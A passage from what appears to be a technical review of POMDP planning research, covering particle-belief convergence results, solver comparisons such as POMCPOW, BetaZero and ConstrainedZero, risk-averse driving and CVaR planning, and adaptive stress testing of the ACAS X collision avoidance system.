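These results did not show that either new solver converges to the best policy. Lim and colleagues, who include Sunberg and Kochenderfer, later proved a more general result about planning with particles. They define a particle belief MDP, in which each state is a set of C weighted particles and each transition is a particle filter update of the kind PFT-DPW uses. With enough particles, the optimal value of every action in this MDP is within any chosen error ε of its value in the original POMDP:

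|Q\*(b, a) − Q\*ₚ(b̄, a)| ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here b̄ is the particle version of belief b, and Q\*ₚ is the optimal value in the particle belief MDP. The proof uses a third algorithm, too slow for practical use, whose estimates converge to both Q\*ₚ and the POMDP's optimal value, so the two values must be close. An algorithm that nearly solves the particle belief MDP therefore nearly solves the POMDP, with its error on the MDP added to the gap between the two values.

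The probability of failure shrinks roughly as C^D × exp(−tC), where D is the number of steps. The constant t depends on the rewards, the desired accuracy and the ratio between how likely a sequence of observations can be under one sequence of states and how likely it is on average. A very precise sensor makes this ratio large, because few particles then match any given reading. The bound does not depend directly on the number of possible states or observations. The theorem also requires a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and a known observation model.

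Each simulated transition moves C particles instead of one state, so it takes about C times as long. The bound is far too conservative to use for choosing C. With five actions, ten steps and a discount factor of 0.95, Lim and colleagues' formula requires about 2 billion particles to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95% probability. In their experiments, fewer than ten particles were enough to come close to the best scores on Light Dark and Sub Hunt, while scores on the other problems kept improving with more.

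The theorem led to a simpler solver, Sparse-PFT, which runs a standard MDP tree search on particle beliefs and allows each action a fixed number of branches. Sunberg and Kochenderfer had already suggested that a fixed limit might be enough. With their tuned settings for POMCPOW in Light Dark (k = 5 and α = 1/15), the limit rises only from 5 to about 8 over 1,000 visits.

In new tests with one second per step, Sparse-PFT scored 86.0 in Sub Hunt, against 84.9 for PFT-DPW and 73.5 for POMCPOW. POMCPOW scored highest in the fully continuous Van der Pol Tag, with 26.3 against 15.2 for Sparse-PFT. AdaOPS, a 2021 solver that merges similar observation branches, scored highest of the solvers in Light Dark, with 61.7 against 60.6 for POMCPOW. A hand-written rule of going to the light and then jumping to the goal scored 62.0, so little room for improvement remains there.

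The guarantee does not cover POMCPOW because its nodes don't hold a fixed number of particles. A node starts with one particle and gains more as the search revisits it, so early value estimates come from beliefs that are far too certain. POMCPOW's score in Light Dark fell as planning time rose from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds, and Lim and colleagues suggest that single-particle beliefs may be the cause.

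Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, proved an error bound for Voro-POMCPOW, a variant of POMCPOW. When a node is full, Voro-POMCPOW matches a new observation to the nearest existing one instead of picking an existing one at random, as POMCPOW does. It also uses a different exploration formula. One part of the bound shrinks with more simulations, and another shrinks as the groups of observations become finer.

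In 100 runs of a modified Light Dark problem, the variant's average return was 6.04, essentially the same as POMCPOW's 6.09. The computed error bound was about 2.0 at 90% confidence, which is wide for returns of about 6. Kong and Indelman had to add a little uniform noise to the sensor because the proof requires every observation to have some minimum density. The original POMCPOW still has no proof of convergence.

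### Do these solvers need too much?

POMCP and DESPOT can plan with only a simulator. POMCPOW and PFT-DPW also need the value of Z for any observation and state, so a POMDPs.jl user can leave the transitions to a simulator but must write out the observation model. This is easy for a range sensor with normally distributed errors but much harder for a camera, because nobody has a simple formula for the probability of an image.

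Sunberg and Kochenderfer reply that an ordinary weighted particle filter needs the same information, that such filters are common in robotics, and that an approximate model may be good enough. They also doubt that a tree search could work without some measure of whether a state fits a history. Even POMCP needed more than a simulator in practice, because Silver and Veness used a hand-designed method to replenish its particles between steps.

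The reply is convincing for robots that already run a particle filter. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a solver can sometimes work without the model. The paper's offline solver, POMCGS, simulates many observations, sorts them into clusters and treats the states in each cluster as one belief. It also merges similar beliefs, which turns the tree into a compact graph that a robot can follow without further planning.

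They tested it on benchmark problems from POMDPs.jl, which suggests that groups outside Stanford still use the framework. For the problems below, POMCGS had one to three hours to compute a policy in advance, while POMCPOW had three seconds of planning per step. Their version of Light Dark has three actions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Problem | POMCGS | POMCPOW |
|---|---|---|
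| Light Dark | 3.74 | 3.29 |
| Bumper Roomba | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| Lidar Roomba | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Laser Tag | −19.42 | −9.46 |

In the Roomba problems, a cleaning robot must work out where it is and reach a target. The difference with the lidar sensor is within the statistical error. It is larger with the bumper sensor, but You and colleagues say they could not tune POMCPOW to do as well, so some of the gap may come from its settings. POMCGS failed in Laser Tag, where each observation has eight distance readings. Clusters there may group together states that the robot needs to tell apart, a weakness much like that of the bins in Sub Hunt.

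### Longer plans and faster hardware

Tree search also has trouble looking far ahead, which other recent solvers address. POMCP tries every available action at each node, so the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. PORPP, the solver in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025), instead draws actions from a reference policy and penalizes plans that depart too far from it. A formula then gives the best trade-off between reward and this penalty without a search over all actions. Each improved policy becomes the reference for the next round.

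With 10 seconds of planning per step, PORPP succeeded in 88% of runs in a three-dimensional maze, compared with 13% for POMCP. In a simulated helicopter rescue that takes about 150 steps, PORPP succeeded in 90% of runs and POMCP in none. PORPP had the advantage of an action sampler that proposed collision-free routes, while POMCP chose among 16 fixed directions. The sampler alone succeeded in 29% of maze runs and no rescues, so it does not explain the whole gain.

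In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, because one of their baselines was a version of POMCP with the same kind of fast route planner as their own solver, ROP-RAS3. ROP-RAS3 had a higher success rate than every baseline on problems with up to 35 state dimensions and 3,000 steps of lookahead. Its convergence analysis adapts that of Lim and colleagues by replacing the total number of actions with the number the solver samples.

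*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) adapts PORPP's method to run up to 60,000 simulations at once on graphics processors. The resulting solver, VOPP, found near-optimal policies at least 20 times as efficiently as HyP-DESPOT, an earlier parallel solver. For continuous observations, however, VOPP relies on a fixed set of samples chosen in advance. This is another form of discretization, so problems like Sub Hunt would be a useful test.

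PORPP and ROP-RAS3 were built for much longer plans than the 2017 benchmarks require, and their published comparisons use POMCP and DESPOT variants as baselines, not POMCPOW. Those comparisons therefore don't show whether either solver is better than POMCPOW when the plan is short and the main difficulty is continuous observations. Researchers still use POMCPOW for this kind of planning. *Optimizing Lithium Production Decisions under Geological, Demand, and Pricing Uncertainties* (2026) uses it to weigh profit against emissions when deposit sizes and future prices are uncertain.

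Beliefs over many variables remain difficult for all of these solvers. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the averages that the search estimates by simulation. When a belief covers many uncertain quantities, simulated rewards and observations vary more from run to run, so the solver needs more simulations to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

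## Safe driving, limits on failure and safety testing

The lane-changing benchmark from the 2017 solver tests is part of a longer study of how self-driving cars should act around drivers whose temperament they cannot observe. A car designed to plan for the worst from every driver may never find a gap, but if it treats them all as typical, it may pull in front of someone who leaves no room.

### Inferring how other people drive

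In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017), Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer measured how much a car could gain by estimating how patient or aggressive each driver around it is. In their simulation, the car must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. The other drivers follow standard traffic formulas with eight hidden parameters. The most aggressive drivers want to travel at 140 km/h with a one-second gap to the car ahead, and the most timid prefer 100 km/h and two seconds. The car measures every position and speed exactly, and a particle filter estimates the hidden parameters from how each driver moves.

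The study compared four planners:

- The baseline treats every driver as average.
- The most-likely planner makes a best guess about each driver and then plans as if the guess were correct.
- The POMDP planner, a version of POMCP-DPW, plans with the whole belief.
- The all-knowing planner sees the true parameters. No real car could do this, but it shows the most that inference could achieve.

When the eight parameters varied independently, the all-knowing planner did far better than the baseline. When both averaged 0.5 hard braking manoeuvres per run, it reached the target lane in half the time, 9 seconds sooner. When both took an average of 10 seconds to reach the lane, it caused half as much hard braking. The POMDP planner closed about half of this gap, while the most-likely planner barely improved on the baseline.

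The results changed when the parameters were correlated, so that a driver who likes to go fast also follows closely and rarely gives way. Preferred speed is easy to estimate because cars spend most of their time near it. If the other seven parameters can be inferred from it, a best guess is nearly as good as knowing the true values, and both planners that estimated the parameters closed the whole gap.

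Sunberg and colleagues credited the POMDP planner's advantage partly to accounting for what the car would learn later. This is doubtful, because POMCP-DPW behaves like QMDP when observations are continuous. The advantage more likely came from considering many possible drivers instead of one. The POMDP planner also ran five times as many simulations per step as the others.

In a follow-up, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) used POMCPOW and made the comparison more even. All the planners used the same kind of tree search, so they differed mainly in how they treated uncertainty. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also added the benchmark's limit of 1,000 metres and counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or slowed below 54 km/h. They ran each setting 5,000 times.

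One new baseline assumed that every driver's character changed at random at each step, so the car could not learn about any of them. This made the car overcautious, and it failed to reach the target lane in more than 80% of runs. The baseline that treated every driver as average usually reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. Compared with these two, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. It clearly beat QMDP only when the parameters were independent or weakly correlated.

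Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested how the planner performs when its model of the driver population is wrong. Wrong assumptions about correlation did little harm. Performance fell considerably when drivers varied more than in the planner's model, but hardly at all when they varied less. This suggests that designers should assume a wider range of drivers than they expect.

These tests changed the parameters but kept the traffic formulas, which researchers developed to reproduce the flow of traffic rather than the choices of individual drivers. The simulated drivers also never change their intentions, and the simulation rules out crashes. The studies therefore show how much inference helps if people drive roughly as the formulas predict, but not how many collisions it would prevent.

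### Why a penalty does not set the failure rate

Both driving studies balanced safety against speed by subtracting a penalty for each dangerous event. In two of the follow-up's tests, raising the penalty at one point produced more unsafe runs, although hard braking per kilometre fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer think the car became more cautious and stayed on the road longer, which gave it more time to get into unsafe situations.

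Even with an accurate planner, a penalty for failure doesn't directly set the failure rate. If a failure loses 100 points, the planner will accept an extra 5% chance of failure to gain just over 5 points, but only an extra 1% chance to gain just over 1 point. The failure rate therefore depends on which opportunities come up, and a designer who needs it below 1% has to try different penalties and measure the result.

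A chance-constrained POMDP states the requirement directly. It maximises expected reward subject to a limit Δ on the probability that the agent ever fails:

maximise V^π(b₀) subject to F^π(b₀) ≤ Δ

Here π is the policy, b₀ is the starting belief, V is the expected reward and F is the probability of failure. Aviation regulators often write safety requirements in this form. To use this form, a planner must estimate the chance of failure far into the future, and simulating that far ahead from every belief in a search tree takes a lot of computation.

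### BetaZero learns what to search

SISL's approach builds on BetaZero, a solver that Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023) designed for problems that need long plans. For these problems, solvers such as POMCPOW often depend on hand-written rules of thumb. BetaZero learns its own by adapting AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, to search over beliefs.

Before the agent acts, BetaZero repeats two steps. It first runs many simulated episodes with tree search, recording each belief, the search's ratings of the actions and the total reward that followed. It then trains a neural network to predict the ratings and the reward from the mean and standard deviation of the belief. In the next round, the search starts with the actions that the network rates highest, which makes the tree narrower, and uses the network's reward predictions instead of rollouts, which makes the tree shallower.

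AlphaZero trains its network to copy how often the search visited each action. Updating a belief is slow, so BetaZero can afford few visits, and many of them go to exploration. It therefore weights the visit counts by the estimated values:

π(b, a) ∝ [exp Q(b, a) ÷ Σ exp Q(b, a′)] × [N(b, a) ÷ Σ N(b, a′)]

An action gets a high rating only if the search both visited it often and found it valuable.

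The table gives mean rewards over 100 runs. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks on a grid, and in mineral exploration, an agent drills test holes before deciding whether to mine. Light Dark has only three actions here, unlike in the 2017 tests.

| Problem | BetaZero | AdaOPS | POMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 16.8 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 20.2 | 20.7 | 11.1 |
| RockSample, 20 rocks | 13.1 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
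| Mineral exploration | 10.7 | 3.3 | 9.4 |

AdaOPS did as well as BetaZero with 15 rocks because it could first solve a version of the problem with no uncertainty. Solving that version became too slow with 20 rocks. BetaZero's lead over POMCPOW in mineral exploration is within the statistical error, but POMCPOW used hand-written rules on that problem and scored only 5.4 without them.

BetaZero needed about 46 minutes of training for Light Dark and more than six hours for mineral exploration. It also assumes that the model is known. It summarizes the belief with a mean and a standard deviation, which cannot distinguish one broad range of possibilities from two separate ones. The search still uses the full belief, which reduces the effect of this lost information.

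### ConstrainedZero and its moving threshold

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, added a third output to the network, the probability of failure. During training, each step of an episode counts as a failure if the agent fails then or later. If an action has probability p of failing immediately and the network predicts a probability p′ of failing afterwards, the search combines them as

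p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ controls how much later failures count. With p = 0.01, p′ = 0.02 and δ = 1, the total is about 0.03. The search averages these totals for each action, as it does with rewards, and then picks the best action among those below a threshold.

With a fixed threshold, no action qualifies when every available action exceeds it. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief in the tree its own threshold, which starts at the designer's limit Δ₀. When an action's estimated risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a small step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. With a limit of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The search also keeps the threshold within the range of risks it has found, so at least one action always qualifies.

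The table shows failure rates over 100 runs. The collision avoidance problem is a simplified version of ACAS X. In the carbon storage problem, an agent injects carbon dioxide underground and fails if any leaks.

| Problem | Limit | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | No neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

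The version with no network met the limit in Light Dark but earned a reward of only 1.9, against 13.1 for ConstrainedZero. The fixed threshold did poorly even though it is a stricter rule, probably because the search gives a score of zero to every action over the threshold. When all the actions are over it, nothing steers the search towards the safer ones.

In Light Dark, Moss and colleagues also ran BetaZero with penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of these penalties, and the designer only had to state the limit.

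However, the limit is only a target, because the threshold can rise above it and the network that estimates the risk may be wrong. A hundred runs are also too few to confirm a 1% limit, since a system that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

### Planning for the worst tenth

Some designers may care more about how severe bad outcomes are than about the probability of failure. The usual measure of severity is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Consider a danger zone that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average reward is zero, so a planner that maximizes average reward does not penalize entering the zone. With α = 0.1, CVaR is 90, because it averages only the worst 10% of outcomes.

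Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, built this measure into POMCPOW and PFT-DPW. At each step, their planners add the expected immediate cost to the CVaR of what may follow:

Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ CVaR[V(b′)]

On two benchmarks with α = 0.1, this cut tail risk by 17% and 35% for POMCPOW and by 37% and 51% for PFT-DPW. An improvement was likely, because the new planners minimise this risk measure and the ordinary ones do not.

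A second method applies CVaR to the current belief instead. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), the planner judges each action by its cost in the worst tenth of the states the agent might be in now, and averages over the future as usual:

Q(b, a) = CVaR[c(s, a)] + γ E[V(b′)]

The newer method changes only the cost calculation, so it works with existing solvers. Its error bound is also better because it includes the factor of up to 1/α only once, while the iterated version's bound grows by up to that factor with each step of lookahead, or up to tenfold per step when α = 0.1.

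The tests recorded dangerous events as well as the risk measure. This table gives the average number of events per run for the three versions of POMCPOW, over 500 runs of each.

| Problem | Ordinary | Risk in future beliefs | Risk in current belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark with obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Laser Tag with danger zones | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
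| PacMan | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Both methods reduced danger on every problem, but the newer one was not always better. In the pushing task, where the route to the goal passes an obstacle, it often stopped pursuing the goal and reached it in 33% of runs, against 64% for ordinary POMCPOW. The iterated version reached it in 71%, with fewer collisions than ordinary POMCPOW, which may make it the better choice there. The tests ran in Pariente and Indelman's own Python package, which also includes BetaZero and ConstrainedZero, according to their paper *POMDPPlanners* (2025).

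### Searching for likely failures

In all these experiments, the planner and the simulated world shared most or all of the same model. The main objection to the safety results is that they depend on that model being accurate. A plan that fails 1% of the time in a simulator may fail at a very different rate in a world where sensors fail or people act in ways the simulator leaves out.

Validation researchers respond by testing the finished system separately, preferably against a more detailed model than the one used for planning. Random tests are inefficient because good systems rarely fail. Adaptive stress testing turns the search for failures into a decision problem of its own. The agent is now the tester, and its actions are the chance events around the system, such as another aircraft's turns and climbs. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne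 Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the tester's rewards:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of what just happened.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the tester scores likely failures higher than unlikely ones. Three events with probability 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.125, while events with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a combined probability of only about 0.008. The distance penalty gives the search something to improve before it finds a failure.

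The tester doesn't need to see inside the system. Simulators draw their chance events from a random number generator, and the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same events. A tree search can therefore choose seeds as its actions and return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

Kochenderfer and colleagues first used the method on a prototype of ACAS X in 2015 and found simulated near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues then looked for cases where ACAS X fails but TCAS does not. They ran a simulator of each system from the same seeds and rewarded the tester for a failure with ACAS X and a safe outcome with TCAS.

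They searched 2,700 encounters, at three hours of processor time each, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X, all from only ten encounters. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued instructions for both to level off, but they could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its original instructions, which now brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter with TCAS, the system gave no instruction and the aircraft passed safely.

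In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts later, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or turning fast. Lee and colleagues judged these encounters to be very rare in practice and ACAS X to be much safer overall. The search looked only for cases that favour TCAS, so it cannot establish that ACAS X is much safer overall, and its figure of 28 in 27,000 is not a failure rate.

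The test partly answers the objection about models. Its encounters came from a statistical model of US airspace that was based on radar data and was more detailed than the model that produced the ACAS X table. But the simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a disaster like Überlingen, where one crew flew against its TCAS instruction.

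Moss later wrote POMDPStressTesting.jl, a Julia package that applies adaptive stress testing to other systems. The user supplies functions that run the simulator, measure the distance to failure and detect when a failure has occurred.

Lee and colleagues point out that formal proofs can cover every state but require a fairly simple model, while simulations can use detailed models but check only some of the possible paths. *Algorithms for Validation* (2025), a textbook by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Moss, covers both approaches. It also explains how to estimate the probability of failure, which a search for the most likely failure does not provide, and how to monitor a system once it is in use. The related Stanford course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, has both aeronautics and computer science course numbers, according to its *Julia* page.

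Kochenderfer has since raised the same concern about AI in general. In an interview published on 11 November 2026, he said he worried about "premature reliance on these technologies before they have been adequately validated", particularly where the stakes are high. The interview accompanied the news, reported in Stanford FSI's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), that he will become co-director of the Stanford center on 1 January 2027. He wants to study which lessons from aviation and nuclear technology apply to AI, including shared standards and the international exchange of safety information.
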